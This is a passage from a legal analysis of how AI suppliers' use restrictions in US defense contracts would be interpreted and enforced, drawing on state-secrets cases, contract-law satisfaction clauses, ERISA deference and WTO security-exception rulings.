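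The companies sued under the Contract Disputes Act. They argued that the government already knew a lot about building stealth aircraft from two Air Force programs, the B-2 and the F-117A, and that its failure to share this knowledge excused their default. The government gave ten members of their legal team access to some secret information about both aircraft but withheld the rest. In 1993, witnesses disclosed secrets that neither side's lawyers had clearance to know. After an Air Force official warned of further leaks, the trial court stopped the companies from gathering evidence on this claim. The case continued for another 18 years, during which the companies won $1.2 billion and lost it on appeal.

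In 2011 a unanimous Supreme Court refused to decide who was right. Justice Scalia wrote that when a contractor has a plausible defense that the court cannot examine without exposing state secrets, neither side can get relief. The companies kept the $1.35 billion and did not get the $1.2 billion. The government had argued that leaving the parties where they stood meant leaving the companies in default, as its contracting officer had found. Scalia disagreed because he was looking at who held the money and property, and the officer's decision was only one step in a process the parties had agreed to. The parties settled in 2014.

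That last point helps suppliers a little, since the Department's reading would not prevail merely because its own officer had adopted it and secrecy prevented a ruling. But leaving the parties where they are favors the side that already has what it wanted, and in a dispute over a secret use of AI, that side is the Department, which has already used the model.

The supplier might lose outright. The Court limited its rule to cases in which secrets block a valid defense and both sides have enough evidence to go to trial. A supplier that alleges a breach has to prove the prohibited use, and when secrecy removes a plaintiff's evidence, the case usually continues without it. The Court applied that principle in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), so three widows had to continue their suit without the Air Force's report on the crash that killed their husbands.

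Scalia called the refusal to decide a "last resort". Many government uses of AI are not secret, and even when a program is secret, a court can sometimes decide the parts of a case that do not depend on classified facts. It might be able to rule on whether "surveillance" covers purchased data without hearing what the Department did with such data. Scalia also expected experienced contractors to plan for the risk that a court would refuse to decide, for example by negotiating when the government pays.

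### Other Transaction agreements

The Contract Disputes Act does not cover Other Transaction agreements, the type Anthropic signed with the Department in 2025, so none of this procedure applies to them automatically. The Washington Technology article reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI received similar agreements that year, each worth up to $200 million. According to Tillipman, the parties may copy the Act's procedures into the agreement but do not have to, and rights to terminate or to have a neutral third party decide a dispute exist only if the agreement includes them.

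If the agreement does not address disputes, the supplier could probably still sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the United States generally. A clause making the Department's decision final would be a bigger problem. The Contract Disputes Act would not override it, and the Wunderlich Act, which applied to "any contract entered into by the United States", is no longer in force. A judge might still refuse to enforce such a clause, perhaps for the reasons Jackson gave. But the government could rely on the *Wunderlich* decision, and it is hard to point to a statute that would clearly prevent that.

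A supplier with enough bargaining power can also use this freedom to get better terms than the Act offers, such as access to usage logs or a right to suspend service during a dispute. It might get a quick hearing before a neutral expert, which is harder to get in an ordinary procurement contract, where the Department of Energy text allows binding arbitration only under agency guidelines and with a cap on the award.

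### Models supplied through a prime contractor

A developer whose model reaches the government inside another company's platform may have no contract with the government for that use. The U.S. Code defines a contractor as a party to a federal contract, so a developer without one cannot itself bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. It has to persuade the prime contractor to bring one on its behalf, and the prime contractor may not want a dispute with its largest customer over another company's usage policy.

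The developer can sue the prime contractor if that company promised to make government users follow the policy and failed to. A court would then interpret the restriction, but the ruling would not bind the agency, which was not a party to the case.

Bitmanagement had also sold through a reseller, and copyright law let it sue the government directly. An AI developer could try this if an agency holds a copy of its model. It would have to show that the use restriction was a condition of the license, as the use of Flexera was, and not just a promise about conduct. It would also have to show that the forbidden use involved unauthorized copying, which may be difficult if the agency only typed a new kind of question into a model it was already entitled to run.

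### Which powers the supplier keeps

Under an ordinary procurement contract, the supplier lacks the power to interpret the restriction first but can get an independent ruling on what it means. An Other Transaction agreement could give the supplier all four powers or none. A supplier working through a prime contractor usually has the weakest position against the government, although it can still refuse to provide its next model. The table applies to suppliers that have not negotiated special terms and have no technical safeguards of their own.

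| Type of agreement | Reads the restriction first | Whose reading prevails in a dispute | Knows the facts of use | Consequence the supplier can impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract under the Contract Disputes Act | The agency | A board or court decides afresh, unless the wording is self-judging or secrecy prevents a ruling | The agency; the supplier may obtain evidence once it sues | Usually a claim for money, possibly a declaration; under Alternate I it must keep working meanwhile |
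| Other Transaction agreement | The agency | Probably a court, if the agreement is silent | The agency | Probably a suit for money |
| Supply through a prime contractor | The agency or the prime contractor | A court can interpret the supplier's contract with the prime contractor, but its ruling does not bind the agency | The agency, and perhaps the prime contractor | A suit against the prime contractor, or possibly a copyright claim against the government |

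OpenAI says it can terminate its February 2026 agreement with the Department for breach. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell whether it would first have to give notice, allow the Department time to correct the problem, or keep the service running during a dispute. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed which type of agreement it signed, and Tillipman notes that it has called the document an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal".

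## What does contract law do when one party may decide what a term means?

Even when a court interprets a government contract for itself, it must apply the words the parties signed, and those words may let one party decide. Private contracts often do this. An employer may owe a bonus only if it thinks the employee has earned one, and an insurer may owe disability payments only if it finds the customer disabled. Judges therefore have a lot of experience deciding how far such a promise binds the party that made it.

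### Promises that depend on the promisor's opinion

Someone who promises to pay a painter "if I feel like it" has promised nothing. Lawyers call this an illusory promise, and it can't support a contract because each side has to take on some obligation before either is bound. A ban on "any use which the Department considers to be mass surveillance of Americans" looks a little like that promise, because the Department could escape the ban by never considering anything to be mass surveillance.

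Courts usually enforce a contract even when one party may decide whether a term has been met. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), the developer Peter Mattei had agreed to pay $57,500 for land next to his planned shopping center. He had 120 days to complete the purchase, which was subject to a real estate firm "obtaining leases satisfactory to the purchaser". Before the 120 days were up, the owner, Amelia Hopper, refused to sell. The trial court sided with her, reasoning that Mattei could always have declared the leases unsatisfactory and so had never bound himself. The Supreme Court of California reversed that decision.

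The court divided satisfaction clauses into two groups. If a clause concerns commercial quality or whether a machine works, a court asks whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns taste or judgment, the party only has to judge honestly. The court put the leases in the second group because their value depended on the rents, the tenants' finances and many other factors. Mattei's duty to judge them honestly made his promise real. The court quoted the first Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, under which a party must be dissatisfied with the performance and not merely with the contract. If land prices had fallen and Mattei had rejected excellent leases to get out of the deal, he would have broken his promise.

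The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, published in 1981, keeps both tests. Under Section 228, courts prefer to ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied, wherever they can practicably judge that. Under Section 205, contracts in general carry the same duty of good faith and fair dealing as federal contracts, a rule that LexisNexis' *The Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* calls well established.

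By this reasoning, the Department's promise about surveillance has some value, because the Department would have to hold its view honestly. A supplier might argue that section 228 also supports an objective test, since a reasonable person can tell mass surveillance from other things. That argument would probably fail, because "which the Department considers" leaves much less doubt than "satisfactory" about whose judgment counts.

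### When the contract grants discretion expressly

The California Court of Appeal's *Third Story Music, Inc. v. Waits* (1995) shows a limit on the duty of good faith. Third Story had transferred to Warner its rights to the music Tom Waits made between 1972 and 1983. The contracts let Warner sell the recordings or "at our election refrain" from doing so. In 1993 an affiliate of Third Story wanted to put four of the songs on an album. Warner had no objection but would not license them without Waits's approval, and he refused. Third Story sued, arguing that Warner had to use its discretion in good faith.

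The court agreed that Warner's freedom to do nothing was, read literally, "a textbook example of an illusory promise". But Warner had guaranteed Third Story a minimum payment, so the contract was binding even without a duty of good faith. The court held that judges may imply a duty that contradicts an express grant of discretion only in the rare case that the contract would otherwise be unenforceable.

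This works against an AI supplier. Courts imply good faith in these cases to keep the whole contract from failing, but the Department's contract is binding because it pays for the model, even if its promise about surveillance commits it to nothing.

Warner's clause, though, differs from one that depends on what a buyer "considers" mass surveillance. Warner could choose for any reason, whereas the buyer must answer a question, and could answer it dishonestly or refuse to think about it. California's courts have treated such a refusal as a breach. Lexplug's *Locke v. Warner Bros. Inc* summarizes a case in which a film studio had discretion over a director's proposals and had paid her everything it owed. The court would not review whether the studio's artistic judgment was reasonable, but it held that the studio broke the contract if it rejected her proposals without considering them.

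Even "sole discretion" may have limits. In Lexplug's *Tymshare, Inc. v. William J. Covell*, the court rejected an employer's claim that those words let it act "for any reason whatsoever". Ropes & Gray's *In New York Law Journal, Litigation Team Examines Implied Covenant* (2024) explains that courts in Delaware and New York have generally let a party use its discretion in its own economic interest, even when this harms the other party, as long as the decision is not arbitrary. By analogy, the Department would not act in bad faith merely because it had a strong operational reason to prefer its own reading.

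A supplier should look closely at which kind of power it is giving the buyer. The wording "any use which the Department considers to be mass surveillance" requires the Department to form an opinion, whereas "mass surveillance, except as the Department permits in its sole discretion" requires almost nothing of it.

### The English test

English law requires more of the party that decides. On May 11, 2009, Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP oil tanker, disappeared in the North Atlantic. His contract provided a death benefit, but not if "in the opinion of the company or its insurers" his death resulted from his own wilful act. BP had five people investigate for about four months, mainly to see whether it should improve its safety procedures. They concluded that he had most likely jumped. A manager read their report, made no further inquiries, and refused to pay Braganza's widow the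 $230,265 she claimed.

The UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow, three to two, in *Braganza v BP Shipping Ltd and another* (2015). Lady Hale stressed that the court had to decide whether BP was entitled to form the opinion it did, not what had happened to Braganza. She observed that a party who makes decisions affecting both sides "has a clear conflict of interest", and that the conflict is worse when that party is much stronger than the other. Courts therefore imply a term to prevent abuse, and she took its content from the rules for reviewing public authorities' decisions.

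Those rules have two parts. A court first reviews the process, asking whether the decider considered the relevant matters and ignored the irrelevant ones. It then asks whether any reasonable decider could have reached the result. BP argued that only the second part applied to contracts. Hale applied both, partly because a judge who looks only at the result may replace the decider's view with his own. The decision must also be honest and consistent with the purpose of the power.

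BP lost because of how it reached its decision. In Hale's view, suicide is so unlikely that an employer needs cogent evidence before concluding that it happened, and the manager had not approached the report in that way. The investigators had also overlooked the real possibility that Braganza went on deck to check the weather before delicate work planned for that morning. The two dissenting judges accepted essentially the same test but, according to the summary that the UK Supreme Court issued with its judgment, thought BP's reasons were good enough to pass it.

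This test is stricter than one that requires only honesty, because an honest decision-maker can still lose by ignoring something obvious. In the location-data example, an agency would have to show that somebody had asked whether profiles of several million Americans might be surveillance. It could then answer no if it had a rational basis.

English judges have been cautious about extending the test. Braganza concerned an employment contract, which carries special duties of trust, and Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on* describes a "lukewarm reception" for the case in disputes between businesses. Burges Salmon's *Time to decide how to exercise contractual discretion* mentions a judge who declined to apply the test to a mortgage, partly because mortgage law already had its own duty of good faith. Hale herself thought that most contracting parties might not have to meet the standards "expected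 of the modern state", but a defense ministry would have trouble relying on that argument because it is part of the state.

### Facts and meaning

BP's clause gave it the power to decide a question of fact, how Braganza had died, but did not clearly give it the power to decide what "wilful act" meant. If BP had found that he slipped while leaning carelessly over a rail, and had called that a wilful act, a court would ordinarily have decided for itself whether the term covered carelessness.

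An AI restriction raises both kinds of question. Whether the phones in a data set belong to Americans is a question of fact, and the agency may well be better placed than a judge to answer it. Whether linking their movements amounts to surveillance is mostly a question about what the contract means. A clause could leave the first question to the agency and the second to a court, but the wording "any use which the Department considers to be mass surveillance" seems to leave both to the agency.

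Interpreting terms and finding facts are hard to separate in practice. Haynes Boone's *Fifth Circuit Resolves Split with Other Circuits on Standard of Review* explains that for years the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi interpreted the terms of employee benefit plans itself but deferred to the administrator on the facts, even when the plan gave the administrator no special power. Littler reports that the court later abandoned this approach after concluding that the distinction did not withstand scrutiny.

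### Benefit plans that let the administrator interpret them

Disputes over employee benefit plans make up the largest body of US cases in which one party has an express power to decide what a document means. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most plans that private employers offer, including pensions, health cover and disability insurance. An administrator decides who qualifies for benefits, and is often the employer or insurer that would have to pay them.

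The basic rule comes from *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989). Firestone had sold its Plastics Division in 1980, and the buyer rehired most of the roughly 500 salaried employees in the same jobs. Six of them asked Firestone for severance pay, which its plan provided to anyone "released because of a reduction in workforce". Firestone, which ran the plan and paid for it out of its own funds, interpreted the phrase to exclude people who had kept their jobs under the new owner. That reading was defensible, and it saved Firestone money.

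The U.S. Supreme Court held that Firestone's reading of its plan deserved no deference. Courts interpret trusts, like contracts, without deferring to either side, and the plan did not give the administrator power to interpret uncertain terms. The Court also rejected Firestone's argument that interpreting a plan is inherently discretionary. Applied to an AI contract, this default favors the supplier. If the contract doesn't say who interprets it, a court won't defer to the buyer's reading of a term just because the buyer interpreted it first.

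But the Court added that if a plan gives the administrator authority to interpret its terms, judges will defer to a reasonable interpretation. Firestone had also warned that fresh review would be costly and would discourage employers from offering benefits. The Court replied that the parties could agree on a narrower standard of review.

In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court cited a brief reporting that many benefit plans gave discretion to administrators that both judged and paid claims. When a plan grants this discretion, Torres and O'Keefe (2022) explain, a court may overturn a decision only if it was without reason, lacked substantial evidence, or was legally wrong. A federal appeals court once wrote that it was only a slight overstatement to say that a decision stands if a judge can read the reasons for it "without a loud guffaw".

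AI suppliers are in a better position than most employees, who rarely help negotiate their plan. A supplier that bargains with the Department over each phrase can at least refuse to sign such a clause, though Anthropic's experience shows that refusing may harm the supplier.

### The case for deferring to the administrator

An administrator who handles thousands of claims under one plan gets to know the plan well and can decide most claims quickly. Judges would not have nearly enough time to decide every disputed claim from scratch. In *Glenn*, the Supreme Court cited an estimate that ERISA plans deny the health claims of 1.9 million people a year. All the federal courts together received 257,507 civil cases in 2007.

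Deference also helps a plan mean the same thing everywhere. Without it, a judge in Ohio and a judge in Texas could read one national plan differently, and the employer would owe different benefits to people in the same job. The Supreme Court relied on this argument in *Conkright v. Frommert* (2010), when it held that an administrator who makes one honest mistake about a plan's meaning does not lose its claim to deference. In a brief in *Glenn*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that market incentives and regulations already push administrators to treat people properly.

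The Department could make versions of all these arguments. It knows its own operations, and it needs one reading of a restriction that every command can follow. But the need for speed justifies only the power to interpret the term first, which the Department already has. An officer in a hurry does not need that interpretation to prevail in court two years later.

The argument from expertise works best when both sides want the same answer from the expert. An insurer that both judges and pays claims has a reason to prefer one answer, which was the problem in *Glenn*. Wanda Glenn, who worked for Sears, had a serious heart disorder. MetLife insured her disability plan and had discretion to decide who qualified. It sent her to a law firm for help applying for federal disability benefits. She won them by showing that she could not do any job, and three-quarters of the backdated money went to MetLife.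 MetLife then found her fit for desk work and ended her benefits under the plan.

The Supreme Court upheld a ruling against MetLife, holding that an administrator who both judges and pays claims has a conflict of interest, even if it is a professional insurer with a reputation to protect. The conflict does not end judges' deference to the administrator, but they weigh it with other factors, and it can decide a close case. It counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less if the insurer has separated the people who judge claims from those who watch its finances. *Discretionary Language, Conflicts of Interest, and Standard of Review* had earlier proposed that courts treat every conflicted insurer's decision as presumptively void, but the Court declined to create any special rule of that kind.

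MetLife's reversal counted heavily against it because the company had profited from both positions. A supplier could use similar evidence if, for example, the Department's own reports had described a foreign government's linking of purchased location data as mass surveillance.

### Unum

The best evidence against deference is the conduct of one large disability insurer, UnumProvident. A federal appeals court wrote that the company "boosted its profits by repeatedly denying benefits claims it knew to be valid" (quoted on the blog Problem Is ERISA, 2012). Internal memos showed that senior officers had counted on deferential review to keep this hidden. State insurance regulators jointly examined its claims handling and reached a settlement with it in 2004.

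In *Testimony Before the Committee on Finance*, DeBofsky (2010) quoted a 1995 memo from Provident, one of the companies that merged to form UnumProvident. Its writer called the advantages of ERISA in litigation "enormous" and listed among them that administrators "may receive a deferential standard of review". DeBofsky represents claimants and was asking Congress to change the law, but the quoted words are Provident's. In *Trust Law as Regulatory Law*, Langbein (2007) argued that the UnumProvident scandal showed a major failing in how federal courts understood their job. He warned that a self-interested administrator would use the freedom *Firestone* allowed to "line its own pockets by denying meritorious claims".

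Unum's conduct was never lawful, even under the most deferential test, because an administrator abuses its discretion when it denies a claim it knows to be valid. But a judge who defers to the insurer generally looks only at the insurer's own claim file, which the insurer can fill with reports from doctors it chose. A well-documented dishonest denial then looks much like an honest one. Although the test was designed to catch bad faith, courts applying it seem to have missed a great deal of it for a long time.

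One insurer's misconduct does not show that most administrators cheat, but regulators took the problem seriously, and many states have banned the clauses from insurance policies. These bans do not cover every claim. In April 2026, according to Law360's *Mealey's Disability Insurance* (2026), a federal judge in Oakland found that Massachusetts law governed a disability claim, so California's ban did not apply and the insurer's decision still received deferential review.

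### How much the standard changes results

Lawyers who bring these cases are sure that the standard of review matters. DeBofsky (2024), in *Accidental Death Ruling Shows ERISA Review Standard's Pull*, calls it "often the decisive factor." Judges occasionally confirm this. DeBofsky's testimony describes a data processing specialist whose neurologist had diagnosed a seizure disorder. The insurer classified the condition as psychiatric, which limited his benefits to 24 months when they could otherwise have lasted until he was 65. The court upheld the insurer's decision but said it might have reached an entirely different one if it had not had to defer to the insurer.

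Good numbers are much harder to find. Sean Anderson of the University of Illinois studied hundreds of federal benefit cases from 2006 to 2010. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Long-term disability claims dominate benefits litigation, study says* reports that disability claims made up over 60 percent of the cases, although only 31 percent of private employees had long-term disability cover. Anderson thought claimants in the disability cases might have raised insurers' conflict of interest so often because it was obvious. Lex Machina found that 82 percent of denied-claim cases from 2016 to 2018 probably settled. Neither set of figures compares how often claimants win under deferential and fresh review.

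Even a direct comparison of win rates could mislead, because so few cases reach a judgment. Claimants who expect a judge to defer may accept small settlements unless their cases are unusually strong. Those who continue to judgment might then win about as often under either standard, even if deference costs most claimants a lot of money.

DeBofsky cites a 2005 study by the actuarial firm Milliman, which estimated that removing insurers' discretion would raise premiums by at most 4 percent. That undercuts the warning that fresh review would make benefits unaffordable. It also suggests, indirectly, that deference changes a fairly small share of all payments, though the effect on disputed claims could be much larger, since insurers pay many claims without dispute.

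AI suppliers are better off than members of these plans in one way: the Department does not save money each time it reads a restriction narrowly, so it has less reason than Unum to cheat. But suppliers are worse off in other ways. ERISA requires an administrator to act solely in the interests of the plan's members, and the Department owes a supplier no such loyalty. A person whose claim is denied also knows about the denial, and knows more about her own health than the insurer does, while a supplier may never learn of the disputed use.

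## What have trade panels done when a state claimed to be the only judge of its security?

A ruling is harder to enforce against a government than against an insurer, and some governments argue that nobody else may rule on questions of security at all. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has dealt with that argument repeatedly since 2019. Its more than 160 members promise to limit their tariffs and treat one another's goods equally, with an exception for security. If one member accuses another of breaking a promise, a panel, usually of three people, hears the dispute and issues a report. In seven reports between 2019 and 2022, panels ruled on governments that relied on the exception.

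### The words of Article XXI

The exception is in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947. Whatever else the agreement requires, paragraph (b) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The paragraph then lists three kinds of action:

- action relating to nuclear materials;
- action relating to trade in arms, or in other goods that supply a military;
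- action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

"Which it considers" is typical self-judging wording, but it is unclear how much of the sentence it governs. It may govern only "necessary", so that the state decides whether it needs the measure and a panel decides everything else. It may also let the state decide what its essential security interests are. Or it may extend to the list as well, so that the state decides whether there is an emergency. On the broadest reading, a government could justify a tax on foreign cheese just by declaring that it considers the tax necessary in an emergency.

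### The case for leaving everything to the state

The United States has defended the broadest reading on grammatical grounds. In its *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, filed in a dispute over steel, the Office of the US Trade Representative pointed out that "taken in time of" echoes the earlier words "taking any action". On this reading, the emergency is part of the description of the action that the state "considers necessary", so a panel that decided for itself whether there was an emergency would be separating parts of a single phrase.

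The same grammar can support the opposite conclusion. If a company lets its staff buy "any equipment they consider necessary, made in Europe", they can decide what equipment is necessary but not whether it counts as made in Europe.

Russia told the WTO panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) that the organization is in no position to determine what a state's security interests are or whether an emergency exists. It wanted the panel to record that Russia had invoked Article XXI and go no further. The United States, a third party in the case, first told the panel that it "lacks the authority to review" such a claim. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but argued that no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers essential to its security.

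This argument has some force. Panelists know little about a military threat except what the state tells them, and Article XXI(a) lets the state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A state could therefore have a good reason for a measure but be unable to show it to the panel.

In a dispute with Hong Kong, the United States also argued that WTO members never consented to "legal review" of how a state uses its right to protect itself (USTR, *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America*, 2022). In practice, a government that believes its safety is at stake is unlikely to drop a measure because a panel of three trade experts rules against it.

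The panel summarized the views of ten WTO members that were not parties to the Russian dispute, and only the United States denied that the panel could review the claim. But some of the others wanted very little review. Canada would have let the state decide even whether there was an emergency, as long as it offered some support for its good-faith belief. Singapore called that question "inherently subjective".

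### What the drafters intended

For about seventy years no panel interpreted Article XXI. The drafting history is more useful for understanding the article than this lack of rulings, which is weak evidence because until 1989 a government accused of a breach could prevent a panel from being set up.

The wording comes from negotiations over a charter for an International Trade Organization that was never created. A draft from early 1947 did not mention what a state considers necessary. That July, the US delegation in Geneva split over how to change it. The War Department's representative wanted each member to have independent power to interpret the exception. Other delegates feared that some countries would abuse that power, and one said it would be "far better to abandon all work on the Charter". For its account of this split, the panel relied on the legal scholar Kenneth Vandevelde, who has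 studied the delegation's internal papers.

The delegates had to choose between two phrases. The first let a state take any action it considered "to be necessary and to relate to" a listed subject, such as an arms shipment or an emergency. The second kept "relating to" separate, so that the state judged only whether the action was necessary. The delegation voted for the second. The US proposal used that wording and became, with small changes, Article XXI.

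The American delegate took a similar position in an open meeting on July 24. That meeting matters because other countries never saw these minutes, and the United States could fairly object that those countries did not agree to anything in them. At the meeting, the Dutch delegate worried that a country could call the unsigned peace treaties an emergency and protect its farmers for as long as it liked. The American replied that an exception for anything "relating to a Member's security interests" would "permit anything under the sun", and that the drafters had tried to limit it. His example of an emergency was the period from 1939 to 1941, when the United States was not yet at war but strictly controlled its trade.

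Two of his other statements help the American case today. He said that a state at war must be able to determine its security interests "for itself". He also said that others could not accuse a state acting under the exception of violating the charter, although a country that suffered could seek "redress of some kind". But he was speaking of action that did not conflict with the terms of the exception, and somebody has to check whether a given action conflicts with them.

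In a later dispute, USTR's *Third Party Submission of the United States of America* (2019) argued that sources beyond the text confirm that the exception is self-judging. The 1947 record doesn't support that claim for the listed circumstances. It gives the United States a better argument about what a complaining country should receive, which matters for the reforms now under discussion.

### Russia – Traffic in Transit

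Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and armed conflict began in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine had been sending goods by road and rail across Russia to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia began restricting certain plant and animal products in November 2014. From January 2016 it made the transit traffic detour through Belarus and use special seals and registration cards. In July 2016 it banned some of the goods unless one of the two destination countries requested an exemption and Russia granted it. Ukraine complained that Russia had broken its promise of free transit. Russia relied on Article XXI and did not answer the specific claims.

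The panel first decided that it could hear the case. Schill and Briese had argued ten years earlier that tribunals generally can. If a state could decide for itself whether the listed circumstances existed, the list would limit nothing, and the state's obligations would depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will" of that state. Contract lawyers object to illusory promises for the same reason.

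The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disputes do not count, however serious, unless they raise concerns of defense or public order. The UN General Assembly had recognized the situation between Russia and Ukraine as involving armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia over it. The panel found that this was enough to establish an emergency, and that Russia had introduced all its restrictions while the emergency continued.

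The panel then considered which interests Russia was protecting. It took "essential security interests" to mean those tied to the basic functions of a state, such as protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Each state may generally define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith. It may not take a trade interest it had agreed to protect within the WTO system and relabel it as security.

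A state also has to explain its interests well enough for a panel to believe in them. In a war, the reasons for closing a border are fairly obvious, but the further a situation is from armed conflict or a breakdown of order, the more specific the state has to be.

Good faith also applies to the link between the security interests and the measure. The panel asked only whether the restrictions were so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect those interests. If they passed that test, Russia alone could judge whether they were necessary. The panel did not ask whether the detour through Belarus improved security or whether a less restrictive measure would have worked.

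### Why Russia won

Russia would describe the emergency only through a "hypothetical question" to the panel about unrest in a neighboring country, refugees, and loss of control over a border. When the panel asked how close this was to reality, Russia's representative pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's reports to the WTO, which mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel called Russia's account "minimally satisfactory". It would probably have demanded more if the emergency had been further from war.

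Ukraine argued, with good reason, that Russia's real motive was to punish it for joining a trade agreement with the European Union instead of a Russian-led union, rather than to protect Russian security. The panel agreed that the 2016 restrictions directly followed the start of that agreement, but considered this only part of the explanation, because Ukraine's turn toward Europe was connected to the events that led to the emergency. Proof of an economic motive therefore did not defeat the defense, because a security motive remained plausible.

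The panel also declined to consider which country was responsible for the emergency. This made its task easier, since a trade panel is badly placed to rule on the annexation of Crimea. But it meant a state could invoke an emergency it had largely created.

Russia therefore won, although the panel had rejected its main argument. WTO members adopted the panel's report on April 26, 2019. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* calls the outcome unusual because the panel found no breach.

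### Saudi Arabia: one measure passes and another fails

On June 5, 2017, Saudi Arabia and several other countries cut off relations with Qatar. Meanwhile, beoutQ, a pirate broadcaster based in Saudi Arabia, was showing sports coverage to which beIN, a Qatari company, held the rights. WITA, a trade association in Washington, reports that beIN could not hire Saudi lawyers to enforce its rights and that no criminal actions followed.

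In *Saudi Arabia – Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2020), a second WTO panel applied the approach from the Russian case. The security exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property has the same wording as Article XXI(b). The panel accepted that the break in relations was an emergency, then looked at each measure separately.

The panel accepted Saudi Arabia's security defence for keeping beIN, a Qatari company, out of the Saudi courts. Saudi Arabia had ended nearly all dealings with Qataris, and stopping its lawyers from working for beIN was plausibly part of that policy. The panel rejected the defence for the failure to prosecute beoutQ because it saw no plausible connection to Saudi security. The Saudi authorities could have prosecuted a pirate on their own territory without dealing with Qatar, and the piracy also harmed sports leagues and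 other rights holders in countries with which Saudi Arabia had no quarrel.

The ruling against Saudi Arabia was the first in the trading system's 73-year history to reject a security defense, according to *A Look at the WTO Panel Report* (Sanklecha, 2020). It shows that a real emergency does not excuse everything a state does while it lasts. But the case was easy, because it is hard to see how leaving beoutQ alone would have protected Saudi Arabia. A government with a somewhat more plausible explanation might have succeeded.

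### The American cases of December 2022

In 2018 the United States imposed extra duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum, under a US law that permits tariffs on national security grounds. The same three panelists heard separate complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, according to the WTO's report on the Turkish complaint. The United States argued that Article XXI(b) was entirely self-judging. It mainly pointed to the world's excess steelmaking capacity as the emergency, according to IELP Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section* (2022).

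The WTO (2022) panel on China's complaint found that the United States had not shown an emergency in international relations, so the security exception did not apply. The evidence included a communiqué of the G7 group of large economies and a statement by the chair of an economic ministers' meeting. Both described excess capacity as a serious concern, but they listed it among many other economic topics and called for more cooperation.

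According to the blog, the growing rivalry with China might have been a better choice of emergency for the United States to name, but it would hardly have explained duties on steel from Norway, a military ally.

The dispute over Hong Kong was closer. The United States had concluded that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough and required its goods to be labeled as coming from China. The WTO (2022) panel in *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* held that Article XXI(b) is "not entirely self-judging" and required something close to a breakdown in relations. The news site WHTC reported that the panel accepted that tensions had risen, but found that they had not risen far enough. This appears stricter than the test in the Russian case, under which "heightened tension or crisis" could be an emergency, and the United States might have had a better chance under that earlier wording.

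All five American defenses failed on the one condition that the panels judged entirely for themselves, so the panels never reached the questions about good faith and plausibility. Under that more lenient part of the test, panels had rejected only one measure, the failure to prosecute beoutQ. No panel in the seven reports had to find that a government was lying about its motives.

### What the losing states did

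A member that loses before a panel can appeal to the WTO's permanent tribunal, the Appellate Body. Until the appeal ends, the other members cannot adopt the panel's report, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. But the United States has blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for years, and since December 2019 the tribunal has had too few members to hear a case. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* points out that an appeal "into the void" has therefore become a legal way to avoid an unfavorable report.

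Saudi Arabia appealed on July 28, 2020, but nobody was available to hear the appeal, according to antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020). The United States, which had already announced that it would not comply, appealed all five rulings against it in January 2023. FXEmpire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified* reports that the Trade Representative's office did not plan to lift the metal duties in response to the rulings. In June 2025 President Trump doubled the steel duty to 50 percent for most countries and raised the aluminum duty to the same level. In the Hong Kong labeling dispute, a spokesperson said that the United States would "not cede" its judgment on essential security to the WTO, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO rejects US 'Made in China' labeling on Hong Kong goods*.

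| Case | Test that decided it | Result | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, transit of Ukrainian goods (2019) | Emergency judged objectively; interests and plausibility reviewed for good faith | Defense succeeded | None required; members adopted the report |
| Saudi Arabia, keeping beIN out of court (2020) | Plausible link to security | Defense succeeded | None required |
| Saudi Arabia, not prosecuting beoutQ (2020) | Plausible link to security | Defense failed | Appealed into the void; report not adopted |
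| United States, steel and aluminum, four reports (2022) | Emergency judged objectively | Defense failed | Refused; appealed into the void |
| United States, Hong Kong labels (2022) | Emergency judged objectively | Defense failed | Refused; appealed into the void |

The only one of these reports that members have adopted is the one in which the state invoking its security won.

CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* recounts that China, the European Union, Mexico, Canada and Turkey put retaliatory duties on American goods before the panels ruled. They argued that the US metal duties were safeguards, which are temporary measures to protect an industry from a surge of imports. Safeguards can allow affected countries to respond with duties of their own. But the 2022 panel on China's complaint held that the United States had acted under Article XXI, so the agreement on safeguards did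 not apply. A later panel ruled against China's retaliation in 2023. The United States had avoided the safeguard rules by calling its duties a security measure, even though doing so did not justify the duties.

### Proposals to end review

In March 2026 the United States proposed a binding interpretation of the security exceptions. Under its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), each member would decide for itself both whether its action is necessary and "whether one of the required circumstances" is present. A panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. Russia had asked for the same thing in its own case. According to congressional testimony by Shaw (2026), the United States had asserted in a December 2025 package that the exception "was always intended to be self-judging". The American delegates who voted in 1947 had rejected that idea, at least for the listed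 circumstances.

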